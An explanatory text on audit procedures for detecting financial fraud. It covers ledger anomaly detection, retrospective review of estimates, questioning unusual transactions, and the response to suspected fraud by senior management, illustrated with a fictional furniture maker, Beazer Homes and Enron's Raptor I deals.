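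Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, tested whether machine learning could reduce false alarms. They generated 51,076 entries for a fictional garden tool company and planted 573 anomalies. Four conventional filters, for large amounts, large cash payments, late entries and odd hours, flagged all 573 along with 10,019 normal entries. The perfect score means little, because the researchers planted every anomaly among entries that the filters already flagged. When they gave the filter results to a machine learning model as extra input, the best version still found all 573 and cut the false alarms to 1,881.

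That is a large saving, but anomalies made up more than 1% of this ledger. The model wrongly flagged about 3.7% of the normal entries. At the same rate, it would raise about 14,900 false alarms in a ledger of 400,000 entries while catching at most 20 fraudulent ones. Auditors would still need a way to decide which flagged entries to read first.

In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) examined what an auditor would find in the first 100 items on a detector's ranked list. They used the ledgers of four real companies, with between 3,461 and 279,975 postings, and altered 1.5% of the postings to create five kinds of anomaly. On the largest ledger, three of the nine detectors found an average of 98 planted anomalies in the first 100 items. But at least 95.8 of the 98 were postings to an account that the company had never used, so an auditor working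 down that list would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds. On the three smaller ledgers, the best detector found between 29 and 42 anomalies in its first 100 items.

Small choices in preparing the data also made some new accounts hard to detect. The researchers gave every account its own column, so a new account stood out. But they recorded most of the accounts on the other side of each posting only by how often they appeared, and all nine detectors missed nearly all the new accounts on that side.

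The same team tried a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of them anomalous. For five of the detectors, 96 to 99 of the first 100 entries were legitimate but touched a rarely used account. Seldom-used accounts come first on the PCAOB's list of warning signs, but an auditor who relied on that sign alone here would have wasted nearly all their time. Feeding a simulated auditor's findings back into another model raised the average number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40 to 68. The number of different kinds found barely changed, from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight, so the model mostly found more anomalies of the same kinds.

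Researchers have also begun to try language models. *AuditCopilot* (2025) used general-purpose models on a real anonymised ledger and a synthetic one, to explain in ordinary language why an entry looked wrong. Such explanations could help auditors clear false alarms faster. AI agents that can read contracts, invoices and bank statements might help more, since most of the 2,000 hours in the earlier example would go on paperwork. But an agent that relied on HealthSouth's altered invoice would have made the same mistake as a person.

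The error rates in both 2026 studies are for planted anomalies. The real ledgers may also have contained fraud, but nobody had labelled it, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the detectors found any. Real fraud is probably harder to find because, as Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues point out, people often design fraudulent entries to look like ordinary ones.

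## Reviewing past estimates for management bias

HealthSouth's staff had to invent assets and alter invoices to sustain their fraud. A manager who wants a smaller gain can get it without forging anything, by skewing estimates in whichever direction helps.

The furniture maker's finance director might allow for $30,000 of bad debts when $60,000 is more realistic. An auditor who checks the expense entry will find that it matches the director's calculation. The auditor has no supplier to write to and no forged credit note to find. The director may privately expect to lose $60,000, but nobody can check that on December 31.

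A year later, the auditors know which customers paid. They then do a retrospective review, comparing earlier estimates with actual results and looking for errors in the direction management would have wanted.

### Borrowing profit and saving it

A low estimate of bad debts only moves profit forward from the following year. If the director allows for $30,000 and customers fail to pay $60,000, the other $30,000 becomes an expense in the next year's accounts. To stop profit from falling that year, the director has to underestimate again by at least as much.

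Managers can also save profit for later. A reserve is an amount that a company sets aside in its accounts for a cost it expects, such as repairs under warranty. Suppose the furniture maker has a good year, with a true profit of $450,000. The director expects $50,000 of repairs but reserves $90,000, so the company reports $410,000. The next year, true profit is only $280,000. The director says $40,000 of the reserve wasn't needed and releases it, which reduces that year's expenses. The company reports $320,000, and the bank never learns that profit fell below the $300,000 its loan requires.

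Total profit over the two years is $730,000 either way. The fraud lies in the director deliberately setting the reserve too high. Releasing a reserve that has turned out too large is otherwise normal and proper. The IAASB mentions smoothing profit over several periods and reaching a chosen level of profit as reasons for misstating reserves. Auditors who worry only about inflated profit may miss an excessive reserve, because an overly cautious estimate looks prudent.

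### From last year's errors to this year's figures

Auditors first choose which estimates to review. Estimates of bad debts suit this review well because most customers either pay or fail to pay within a year, whereas a lawsuit may take ten years to settle. If there is no outcome yet, the international standard lets auditors compare the original estimate with management's later re-estimate.

Here is the furniture maker's record, assuming that customers owed it about $600,000 at the end of every year:

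| Year | Estimated bad debts | Actual bad debts | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28,000 | $34,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $41,000 | $11,000 |
| 3 | $27,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| 4 | $32,000 | $47,000 | $15,000 |
| 5 | $29,000 | $38,000 | $9,000 |
| 6 | $30,000 | $46,000 | $16,000 |

All six estimates were too low, by $60,000 in total. The auditors then have to separate bad luck from bias, mostly by asking what management knew when it signed each year's accounts. In Year 4, $12,000 of the shortfall came from a hotel chain that had always paid on time but went bankrupt after a fire the following spring, which no one could have allowed for. In Year 6, $11,000 came from a shop that was already five months behind with its payments, and the director had left it out of the estimate.

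The director also kept allowing for losses of about 5%, although losses over the first five years had averaged more than 6%. An honest estimator would probably have raised the rate by then, but laziness could also explain why it stayed the same.

The IAASB's other indicators of possible bias include changing a method or assumptions without new circumstances to explain the change, and adjusting a model's output without justification. If the company's software calculates $44,000 and the director subtracts $14,000 for "better collection", the auditors should ask how collection has improved.

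Finally, they re-examine this year's estimates together:

| Estimate | Reasonable range | Best-supported amount | Amount recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad debts | $30,000 to $50,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Warranty repairs | $40,000 to $60,000 | $50,000 | $41,000 |
| Unsaleable stock | $20,000 to $40,000 | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | | $120,000 | $95,000 |

Each recorded amount is within its range. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, since renumbered AS 2810, a reasonable estimate is ordinarily not a misstatement, even if it differs from the best-supported amount. If the director had recorded bad debts of $24,000, which is outside the range, the misstatement would be only $6,000, the difference between that amount and the nearest reasonable estimate.

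But all three estimates raise profit, by $25,000 in total. If the best-supported amounts would have given a profit of $280,000, the company reports $305,000 and just satisfies the bank. An auditor who signed off each estimate separately could miss this. The PCAOB, in an earlier version of its fraud standard, told auditors to consider whether such differences indicate bias even when each estimate is reasonable by itself.

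### How suspicious is a run of six?

Suppose an honest estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and each year's error is independent of the others. The chance that all six errors favour profit is then (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. For three years it is 1 in 8, so many honest managers will show the same pattern.

The 1 in 64 is the chance that an honest director has six errors in a row that favour profit. The chance that a director with such a run is honest also depends on how many directors are dishonest. Suppose that, at 1,280 similar companies, one finance director in twenty shades the estimate every year and the error always favours profit. All 64 of those directors will have a run of six. So will 19 of the 1,216 honest ones, which means that about 23% of the directors with such a run are honest. After only three years, 152 honest directors would have an unbroken run, more than twice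 the number of dishonest ones.

The assumptions may also be wrong. Bad-debt losses are often lopsided, with many mild years and an occasional terrible one. A director who honestly estimates the average loss will guess too high in most years, so six underestimates would be even more surprising. But a director who estimates the most likely loss will tend to guess too low, and if that happens 60% of the time, the chance of six underestimates rises to about 1 in 21.

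Independence is probably the weakest assumption. A long slump, or an honest mistake in a method the company reuses every year, can push several years' errors in the same direction. If errors always came in matching pairs, six years would give the auditors no more evidence than three independent years, and the chance would be back at 1 in 8.

Auditors also review more than one estimate, and among twenty honest estimates with unrelated errors, there is a 27% chance that at least one will show six errors in a row that favour profit. More data would help, but a company makes most of these estimates only once a year, and within six years its customers, method and finance director may have changed. A run like the furniture maker's is a good reason to examine this year's figure more closely, but it can't prove intent.

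### The hindsight objection

Finance directors can fairly complain that auditors review estimates with hindsight. Once auditors know that a customer went bankrupt, its earlier late payments look like warnings. The best protection against hindsight is to judge the estimate only on information that management had, or could easily have got, when it signed the accounts.

Auditors have their own reason to dislike the review, because if last year's estimate was biased, they may have missed something when they accepted it. The PCAOB replies that the review isn't intended to question auditors' earlier judgments, which they based on the information available at the time, and the IAASB says much the same. This seems right, if incomplete. An auditor could reasonably have accepted $30,000 last year and still learn from the outcome that the director tends to be optimistic, which is useful when the director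 proposes $32,000 this year.

The IAASB, however, extends this reassurance only to judgments that were "appropriate based on information available at the time". If the shop's overdue account was already in last year's audit file, accepting the estimate may not have been appropriate. Paragraph 56 of ISA 240 (Revised) also requires the partner in charge to consider the effect on earlier audits, where relevant, if the auditors find fraud or suspected fraud, unless it is clearly inconsequential. Because reviewing management's judgment can therefore lead auditors to re-examine their own, some may be too quick to accept bad luck as the explanation.

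### When the review happens

Under AS 2401.64, auditors review the previous year's estimates in significant accounts and disclosures, selecting those with an assessed fraud risk. This is slightly circular, because they have to see a fraud risk in an estimate before they look at the record that might reveal one. If the furniture maker's director seems straightforward and bad debts have never caused trouble, the auditors might not review his six years of underestimates.

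Paragraph 28 of the international standard, ISA 240 (Revised), makes the review part of risk assessment, so that its results can shape the rest of the audit. The older version placed it later, among the responses to risks auditors had already assessed. IAASB staff explain that the board moved it to match ISA 540, the standard on auditing estimates, and to reflect "the actual nature of the procedure".

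Paragraph 28 doesn't limit the review to estimates with an assessed fraud risk, but it lets auditors adjust the extent of the review to the type of estimate, so a careless auditor could still do a very superficial review. The absence of a fraud-risk limit probably matters least for the largest estimates, where most auditors would see a fraud risk anyway.

Auditors use the results of the retrospective review again later in the audit. Under paragraphs 50 and 51, auditors who find indicators of bias must consider the review when evaluating whether those indicators point to a risk of fraud, and must re-evaluate the estimates as a whole. Under AS 2401.65, auditors similarly consider whether the circumstances behind a possible bias create a fraud risk, for instance because managers have ordered adjustments to hit an earnings target. If the bias may be deliberate, the IAASB suggests bringing in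 people with forensic skills, who might interview staff or read internal messages.

### Beazer Homes

Beazer Homes, an Atlanta housebuilder, left some profit out of its accounts in good years and reported it when business turned down. The SEC alleged in a 2009 complaint that Michael Rand, the company's former chief accounting officer, had directed the scheme from 2000 to 2007. Rand had spent 12 years at the audit firm KPMG, so he knew how auditors worked.

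Beazer recorded the cost of each subdivision's land, streets and sewers as an asset. Whenever it sold a house, it moved a share of that cost into expenses. It had to estimate the share because it was selling houses before it had finished the development. Suppose the land and streets for 100 houses cost $10 million, so the correct charge is $100,000 a house. If the company charges $103,000, it will have charged $10.3 million by the last sale, and the account will have a balance of minus $300,000, which is a hidden reserve.

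According to the SEC, Beazer overcharged land costs in 23 of the 24 quarters from October 1999 to September 2005. Adding up the quarterly figures gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Effect on pre-tax profit, in millions |
|---|---|
| 2000 | −$3.4 |
| 2001 | −$5.9 |
| 2002 | −$8.4 |
| 2003 | −$4.9 |
| 2004 | −$16.4 |
| 2005 | −$17.4 |
| 2006 | +$25.5 |

In January 2002, Rand emailed earnings targets to the divisions and told some of them to "[s]et aside all the reserves you reasonably can", because earnings for the quarter were too high. Beazer's earnings for the quarter fell from $2.60 to $2.47 a share, still well above the $2.00 that analysts expected.

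A retrospective review could have checked Beazer's land estimates against a clear outcome, since the land account should have been close to zero soon after Beazer sold the last house in a subdivision. In the second quarter of fiscal 2006, the Las Vegas division released $3.1 million of land reserves, more than $2 million of it from two subdivisions that had closed in August and September 2004. An auditor who listed the finished subdivisions and their remaining balances at the fiscal year-end in September 2005 would have found that money still there, about a year after it should have been cleared.

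Beazer also set aside between $1,000 and $4,000 for late repairs on each house it sold. Its policy was to release any unspent money within four to nine months, so listing the reserves older than nine months would have been another simple test. Near the end of 2000, Rand told the Virginia division to keep these reserves so that it wouldn't exceed its profit target.

Subdivisions also offer much more data than one annual total. If dozens of finished developments had all cost less than estimated, chance would have been an unlikely explanation, although a shared instruction or housing market would mean the errors weren't independent. But the auditors would have had to care about errors that lowered profit, and for six years Beazer would have looked merely cautious. A division could also have defended a leftover balance as a sensible allowance for unfinished streets. That explanation would have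 become less convincing when Beazer released the reserve in the same quarter that it needed the income.

In 2008 Beazer accepted an SEC order about the scheme without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Ian J. McCarthy*. The SEC's enforcement director called it an "old-fashioned 'cookie jar'" scheme. A court later convicted Rand at a second trial and sentenced him to ten years, according to the Department of Justice.

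### What auditors do with the history

Even a well-done review helps only if it changes how auditors treat the current estimate. Backof, Martin and Thayer (2020), in *How Do Look-Back Analyses and Evidence Specificity Affect Auditors' Planning Judgments?*, found that the direction of a past error affected auditors' view of management's estimation process only when the evidence about the error was fairly specific. With specific evidence, auditors trusted the process least when the error had suited management's incentives, but they still did not assess a high risk of misstatement. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave auditors procedures for dealing with different levels of risk, and those who trusted the process less then tended to assess higher risk. Some of the auditors may have noticed the problem without knowing what to do about it.

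A record of accurate estimates can also do harm. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright asked 63 senior auditors to assess an investment with no market price. Its value depended on the discount rate used to convert future cash into today's money, with a lower rate giving a higher value. Management wanted to use 11% and cited three comparable companies as support. The most similar company used 14.5% and the least similar used 9%. The researchers told some auditors that management's past valuations of other investments had been accurate, and told the rest that management had needed to cut those valuations materially.

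| | Accurate history | Inaccurate history |
|---|---|---|
| Planned scrutiny (5 is typical, 9 is the most) | 5.33 | 6.57 |
| Reasonableness of the least similar company (out of 7) | 3.45 | 2.30 |
| Discount rate the auditors chose | 12.38% | 14.03% |

The standards intend auditors to apply extra scrutiny after a bad record. Leniency after an accurate record is more worrying, because the evidence for this investment was equally weak in either case. Auditors who were told that management's past estimates had been accurate chose rates that implied an average gain of about $6.7 million, compared with $3.7 million for the others.

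Ten audit partners had assessed the same investment before learning anything about management's record, and chose an average rate of 14.7%. After reading the history, only one changed the rate, from 15% to 16%. The comparison suggests that the good record accounted for most of the harm to the senior auditors' judgments, but the partners were also far more experienced, and no group of senior auditors worked without a history.

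This gives a dishonest finance director a reason to be accurate on small estimates, since auditors may then challenge a large one less. Auditors could reduce the effect by working out their own figure before they look at management's record, as the partners did. The PCAOB already allows auditors to test an estimate by developing an independent one. In May 2025, however, PCAOB staff warned that auditors may anchor on management's figures, and reported that some auditors of smaller companies had tested key assumptions only by asking questions or redoing the arithmetic.

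## Questioning the purpose of significant unusual transactions

A transaction can have a genuine contract, a proper approval and an accurate journal entry, and still exist only to mislead the people who read the accounts.

Suppose the furniture maker's true profit is again $280,000, $20,000 less than its bank loan requires. On December 29 the company sells a warehouse to Northgate, a small property firm, for $300,000. The warehouse was in the accounts at $260,000, so the sale raises profit by $40,000 to $320,000. Northgate pays $30,000 and owes the rest. In February the furniture maker buys the warehouse back for $310,000 by cancelling the $270,000 debt and paying Northgate $40,000 in cash.

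An auditor who traced the December entry would find a signed contract and a real bank deposit. But the company never really gave up the warehouse. In effect, Northgate lent the company $30,000 for two months and earned $10,000, and the company reported the loan as a profitable sale. To discover this, auditors have to ask why the company made the sale.

### Four steps for each transaction

Auditors look for significant unusual transactions by questioning managers, reading board minutes and testing journal entries. Paragraph 66A of AS 2401 requires four kinds of work on each one they find.

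The auditors start by comparing the documents with the explanations they have heard. The furniture maker's finance director says the company no longer needs the warehouse. But the contract lets the company keep using the whole building rent-free, and an attached letter gives Northgate the right to sell the building back before the end of March. Neither term makes sense for a building the company doesn't need.

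Auditors also check that the transaction went through the company's approval process. Here the board approved the sale on December 27, and the minutes describe Northgate as "an outside investor". The approval is genuine, but its value as evidence depends on what the directors knew, and they learned about Northgate from the finance director.

The auditor can also check whether the other party is able to pay. Northgate's last accounts show total assets of $35,000, so it could not pay $270,000 unless it sold the warehouse or got the money from the furniture maker. This check takes little work, and managers who have arranged a sham sale can't easily prepare for it, because the buyer would need real money.

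The remaining work depends on the risk. The auditors might look up who owns Northgate and find that it is the finance director's sister. They might also write to Northgate to confirm the terms. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider confirming the riskiest terms, including any oral side agreements they have reason to suspect.

Auditors must separately evaluate whether the company has properly recorded and disclosed the transaction in its accounts. If the furniture maker had reported a $30,000 loan and disclosed the sister's role, the deal would not have misled anyone.

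### What the nine questions detect

Paragraph 67 lists nine points for auditors to evaluate when they judge whether a transaction's purpose was fraud.

One warning sign is needless complexity, such as a deal that passes through several companies when two would do. But honest tax or legal advice can lead to the same structure, so auditors have to ask what each extra company contributes.

Four of the points help auditors uncover related parties, meaning people or businesses with close ties to the company, such as its executives, their families and firms they control. An independent buyer risks its own money and will usually refuse a bad price, but the director's sister might accept one. Auditors ask whether the deal involves related parties whose figures the company leaves out of its group accounts, or any that managers had not disclosed. They also ask whether the other party could afford the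 deal without the company's help, and whether either side could get terms that a clearly independent party would not offer. The last question matters for parties outside the formal definition, such as a supplier that depends on the furniture maker for most of its sales and might do the director a favour.

Auditors consider linked deals together to see whether they lack economic substance. The December sale looks reasonable alone, but the sale and the buyback together leave the company where it started, except that it has lost $10,000. Another warning sign is a manager who cares more about how a deal will appear in the accounts than about what it achieves.

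Timing can also make a deal suspicious. The PCAOB gives the example of a transaction that a company enters shortly before the period ends and unwinds shortly afterwards. Auditors also ask whether the deal helps the company reach a financial target. Many legitimate sales close in late December, so timing alone is weak evidence.

Finally, auditors consider whether managers have discussed the transaction and its accounting with the board or one of its committees. It is suspicious if they haven't, but managers who do discuss a transaction can still leave out the part that matters.

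### What the PCAOB changed in 2014

Under the earlier rule, auditors had to examine the rationale for a significant unusual transaction only if they became aware of it. The PCAOB amended the rule in June 2014, and the SEC approved the change that October. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standard No. 18* (2014), auditors must now carry out procedures to identify such transactions and to understand and evaluate their purpose. The amendments also added to the list of points for auditors to consider.

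At the same time, the PCAOB adopted a new standard on related parties, now *AS 2410*. Auditors must test whether the company's list of related parties is accurate and complete, much as they do with journal entries, and investigate signs that a party is missing. They must report their evaluation to the audit committee, the board committee that oversees financial reporting. Managers must also state in writing that they have no undisclosed side agreements, although a manager who has hidden one will probably sign anyway.

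Another amendment covers the company's financial dealings with its executive officers. Auditors have to understand these dealings because a bonus or a loan may give an executive a reason to want the company to report a particular profit. They don't have to judge whether the pay is reasonable.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked why a 2010 staff alert on unusual transactions was not enough. The PCAOB replied that the alert had only reminded auditors of existing rules, and that the board's oversight since then had shown a need for more specific ones. The PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard on Related Parties* said more bluntly that audit practice had in many respects "not been up to the task".

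Even after the new rules, the PCAOB's *Broker-Dealer Audit Focus* reported that staff were still finding deficiencies in how auditors tested transactions between brokers or dealers and their related parties, typically parent companies or affiliates. This finding covers only one part of the market, and continuing deficiencies don't show whether auditors have improved since 2014.

### The shorter international rule

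Paragraph 52 of ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors to evaluate whether the business rationale for a significant unusual transaction, or the lack of one, suggests that the company entered into it to commit or conceal fraud. It has no equivalent of the PCAOB's four steps.

The IAASB adds a list of indicators that overlaps heavily with the American one. It includes complex form, parties without the financial strength to support the deal, and managers who stress the accounting over the economics. It omits hitting a financial target and unwinding a deal soon after the period ends, but it does include activities with "no logical business rationale", and an auditor could treat the warehouse buyback as one.

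The IAASB's shorter rule is harder to turn into a checklist, but a hurried auditor could ask the finance director for the rationale, write it down and move on. Other paragraphs should prevent this, because auditors must treat override as a significant risk and so need more persuasive evidence, for instance from third parties. The IAASB also has a separate standard on related parties, ISA 550, so the two systems probably differ less than these paragraphs do. Even so, the PCAOB's version seems better as a minimum, if only because it tells auditors to check whether the other party can pay.

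### Enron and Raptor I

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) called it the largest bankruptcy in US history. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had been running two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron, and the board had agreed to this. A special committee of the board later investigated, and *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) presents its findings.

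Enron owned stakes in other companies, and when those stakes lost value, its profit fell. A company can normally hedge such a risk by paying a financially sound outsider to bear any loss. In 2000 Enron instead set up Talon, a special-purpose entity (a business created for one narrow task), in a deal it called Raptor I:

1. LJM2 put $30 million in cash into Talon. Enron put in its own shares, and rights to more of them, worth about $537 million.
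2. Enron could treat Talon as an outside party if an independent owner controlled it and kept an investment of at least 3% of its assets at risk. LJM2 was to be that owner.
3. Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option to sell it about 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each in October. The shares were then trading at $68.
4. In August, at Fastow's suggestion, the two sides settled the option early and Talon paid LJM2 $41 million. LJM2 had recovered its money and a profit of $11 million, although the accounts still treated its $30 million as at risk.
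5. Only then did Talon agree to cover Enron's losses on investments with a total contract value of about $734 million.

If the investments lost value, Talon would owe Enron money and would have to pay mostly with Enron's own shares. Powers and colleagues concluded that Enron was in practice "hedging with itself".

The PCAOB's current questions did not exist in 2000, but most of the answers would have been alarming.

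| Question | Answer for Raptor I |
|---|---|
| Was the form too complex? | Enron used a new entity, share transfers, loan notes and an option to do the job of an ordinary hedge |
| Did it involve related parties? | Enron's finance chief ran LJM2, and another Enron manager negotiated for it |
| Could the other party pay? | Apart from what Enron had contributed in shares and promises, Talon had about $71 million, including the $41 million from Enron |
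| Were the terms those of independent parties? | LJM2 calculated its annualised return at 193% |
| Did it have economic substance? | Enron kept the risk it was supposedly passing on |
| Was the timing convenient? | Contracts from about mid-September carried the date August 3 |
| Did it help Enron's results? | Raptor I and three similar deals supplied most of Enron's reported profit for over a year |
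| Had managers told the board? | Yes, but they left out important terms |

The option is the easiest part to check because it takes only arithmetic. Dividing $71 million by 7.2 million shares gives slightly less than $10 a share, so Talon's other money would run out once Enron's share price fell about $10 below $57.50. If the price had fallen to $40, Talon would have owed $126 million. Yet Enron paid a price that made sense only if Talon was certain to pay. Enron was also spending $41 million to bet that its own shares would fall, which is odd for a company to do. The committee saw little commercial reason for the option except to get money to LJM2.

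The August 3 date was useful because shares in Avici Systems, one of the hedged investments, peaked that day at $162.50. By the time the parties agreed, the price was about $95.50. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses in that quarter. Powers and colleagues found an administrative reason for giving all the contracts one date, but no direct evidence of why it was August 3.

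From the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1,506 million, excluding a charge for closing the four Raptor deals. Without those deals, it would have reported $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000, the deals turned a loss of $176 million into a profit of $286 million.

### The approvals on paper

Raptor I had many approvals. The board's Finance Committee recommended it on May 1, 2000, and the full board approved it the next day. Enron also had a special approval sheet for deals with LJM2. The chief accounting officer, the chief risk officer and Ben Glisan, who became treasurer that month, signed the one for Raptor I.

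An auditor who checked the dates would have seen that the closing documents were dated April 18, two weeks before the board's vote, and that the managers signed the sheet and a summary of the deal later, between May 22 and June 12. The line for Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, was blank. The standard form also had preprinted check marks in the boxes for compliance with various controls.

But better paperwork would not have made Raptor I a real hedge. Glisan's signature added little independent scrutiny, because he had led the work on the Raptors and reported to Fastow. He had also put $5,800 into a partnership that profited from an earlier LJM1 deal, and received about $1 million within roughly two months.

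The directors knew about some of the deal's risks. Notes from the Finance Committee meeting say "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility", and a list of the deal's risks began with "accounting scrutiny". Managers did not tell the committee that LJM2 would get at least $41 million however quickly it was repaid, and apparently did not mention that hedging would wait until LJM2 had been paid. Powers and Troubh thought that what the directors did hear should have led them to ask detailed questions. Winokur, who had sat on the Finance Committee, took no part in judging the board.

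The directors were reassured that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had reviewed the structure. Andersen had helped design it, and billed Enron about $335,000 for work on creating the Raptors. The committee saw only some of Andersen's papers and could not interview its staff, but it had no doubt that the firm's accountants were able to understand the critical features. Better questions might not have helped much, since Andersen would have been asking about a structure it had already advised on.

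### Knowing what is normal

Auditors can recognise an unusual transaction only if they know what a usual one looks like, and a company can make almost any transaction look normal by repeating it. Enron did more than 20 deals with Fastow's partnerships in two years. In 1999 its directors approved a hedge on shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company, and they believed it had gone well. They saw Raptor I as another version of that hedge.

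Comparing the company with others helps auditors spot unusual transactions. Even if deals with LJM2 had become routine at Enron, a finance chief who buys assets from his own employer would stand out at almost any other company. The comparison works less well in a new industry, where auditors have few other companies to look at.

Auditors may also miss a later transaction that makes an earlier one suspicious. In late 1999, Enron sold seven assets to Fastow's partnerships near the ends of two quarters, and it later bought back five of them. The list of transactions for the year 2000 that managers gave to board committees omitted the buybacks. An auditor could have examined every deal on that list without learning that Enron had reversed earlier sales.

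### When executives have a good explanation

A dishonest executive will rarely admit that a deal has no purpose. Glisan described Raptor I to the Finance Committee as a risk management programme, and thousands of companies hedge to manage risk.

Some explanations are hard to disprove even afterwards. In September 1999, for example, LJM1 paid Enron about $11.3 million for 13% of a company building a power plant in Cuiabá, Brazil. The sale allowed Enron to record $65 million of income on a related gas contract that year. The project then ran into serious trouble, but Enron bought the stake back for $14.4 million in August 2001. The employee who negotiated the repurchase said Enron urgently needed the board seat that came with the stake. Another employee said Fastow had told her from the start that Enron would buy the stake back if no one else did. If she was right, Enron should not have recorded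 the income. The committee could not determine which account was correct.

Auditors shouldn't accept an executive's explanation of an unusual transaction until evidence from outside the executive's control supports it. In *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2014 Audit Cycle*, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), whose members are audit firms, warned auditors against "merely obtaining the most readily available evidence to corroborate management's assertions".

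Such evidence existed for Raptor I. The contracts showed that Talon would struggle to pay if Enron's shares fell along with its investments. Vincent Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, told Powers and colleagues that in early 2000 his team had estimated a 68% chance that the similar Rhythms hedge would fail. Enron's chief accounting officer didn't remember the figure but recalled discussions about credit risk. Fastow told LJM2's investors in April 2001 that their return had not depended on how the hedges performed, which contradicted the claim that LJM2's money was at risk.

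To judge a transaction's purpose, auditors need independent evidence about that purpose. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers gave an opinion supporting the valuation of the shares Enron put into Talon, but a fair valuation doesn't explain why Enron needed Talon. And if Andersen had asked LJM2 to confirm the terms, the reply would have come from a partnership run by Enron's own finance chief.

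When the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for Cuiabá, it matters who has the burden of proof. Enron claimed in its public disclosures that its deals with the partnerships were reasonable compared with deals between unrelated parties, apparently with no factual basis. Under paragraph 18 of AS 2410, if managers state in the financial statements that related-party terms match those of independent parties, auditors must determine whether the evidence supports or contradicts that statement. If they find no evidence either way, the statement is unsubstantiated, however sensible the executive's explanation sounds.

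## What auditors do when a test points to senior management

The furniture maker's auditors have traced the false $40,000 entry to the finance director's login and concluded that the director probably forged the credit note supporting it. They can't give an opinion on the accounts until they know how extensive the problem is, and they suspect the person who would normally answer their questions.

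### From the finding to the opinion

Auditors begin by asking someone more senior than the people who appear to be involved. The IAASB says this should ordinarily be someone at least one level above them, which here means the chief executive. Auditors can also talk to the company's lawyers and internal auditors, read its whistleblower files and bring in a forensic specialist. It would be sensible to copy the ledger before asking anyone, because a director who has forged one document might forge more once the questions start.

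The chief executive may promise to investigate. Paragraph 55 of ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors to evaluate whether the company's investigation and any remedial action are appropriate. This depends largely on who runs the investigation. An outside specialist who reports to independent directors could probably find out much more than the finance director's deputy. At HealthSouth, the compliance director who looked into Diana Henze's complaint couldn't see the documents behind the accounting entries.

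Meanwhile, under paragraph 57, auditors who have found a fraudulent misstatement must reconsider evidence they had already accepted. At the furniture maker, much of it came from the director:

| Evidence accepted earlier | Why the auditors now doubt it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The list of journal entries | The director exported it | The auditors' own extract from the accounting system |
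| The reasons for a low bad-debt estimate | Only the director gave them | Customers' payments since the year-end |
| Amounts owed to other suppliers | The director could have altered the paperwork | Replies to letters the auditors send to suppliers themselves |
| A signed statement that the director knows of no fraud | The director had a reason to lie | None, since nobody else can vouch for what the director knew |

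The auditors also have to test more. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the US standard on evaluating audit results, they cannot assume that a fraud is isolated. If the entry was the only false one in a random sample of 60 from a group of 200, the simplest estimate is that the group contains about three false entries, so the auditors would test the director's other entries.

The IAASB ordinarily treats even a trivial fraud by a senior manager as material, partly because it casts doubt on the integrity of someone responsible for the company's controls. If a finance director invents $900 of travel expenses, the auditors have a serious problem, even though $900 is too little to mislead anyone about profit. The PCAOB is more cautious, warning that a small intentional misstatement could be material and that one involving higher-level management may indicate a wider problem.

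The director may offer to end the matter by reversing the entry. If the reversal lowers profit by $40,000, the director may then report finding $38,000 of previously unrecorded income. The PCAOB gives this kind of offsetting adjustment as an example of management bias, and expects auditors to find out why nobody identified the income earlier.

All this can take weeks. In one of the IAASB's examples, the partner in charge doubts management's integrity and stops the entire audit until the company resolves the matter. The auditors may then need to discuss a later reporting deadline, if the law allows one.

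The opinion depends on what the auditors have learned and what the company has done about it. The table draws on the PCAOB staff guide *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024).

| Situation | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| The company corrects the accounts and the auditors have enough reliable evidence | An ordinary opinion is still possible |
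| The accounts are materially wrong and the company won't correct them | A qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except for a stated problem) or an adverse one (they are not fair) |
| The company keeps the auditors from getting evidence about a possible illegal act that could be material | Generally a disclaimer, in which the auditors decline to give an opinion |
| The company won't take action that the auditors consider necessary | The auditors may withdraw, even if the amount is immaterial |

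Under these standards, Arthur Andersen had reason to withhold its audit opinion, or at least threaten to, when WorldCom refused it access to the computerised ledger.

The international rules lead to similar outcomes. Under paragraph 58, auditors who find material fraud, or can't get enough evidence to tell, must determine how this affects their opinion and take legal advice if appropriate. If exceptional circumstances make auditors doubt whether they can continue the audit, paragraph 59 requires them to determine whether they must report to whoever appointed them or to a regulator, and to consider whether to withdraw. If they withdraw, they must discuss the reasons with management and the board. If the law doesn't let them withdraw, they consider whether to disclaim an opinion instead.

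Withdrawing protects the audit firm, but it can leave investors knowing less than an adverse opinion would have told them.

### Whom the auditors tell

Under AS 2401.79, auditors take any evidence of possible fraud, even of a small theft by a junior employee, to an appropriate level of management. But they should report fraud of any amount involving senior management directly to the audit committee before they issue their opinion. They have to report fraud by other employees directly to the committee only if it materially misstates the accounts.

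Paragraphs 64 to 66 of ISA 240 (Revised) are similar. Auditors tell an appropriate level of management about fraud or suspected fraud, and they must also tell the board if it involves managers or employees with significant roles in internal control. If they suspect management, they must discuss with the board the further work needed to complete the audit. They also raise other relevant concerns about fraud, such as management's failure to fix a known weakness in its controls.

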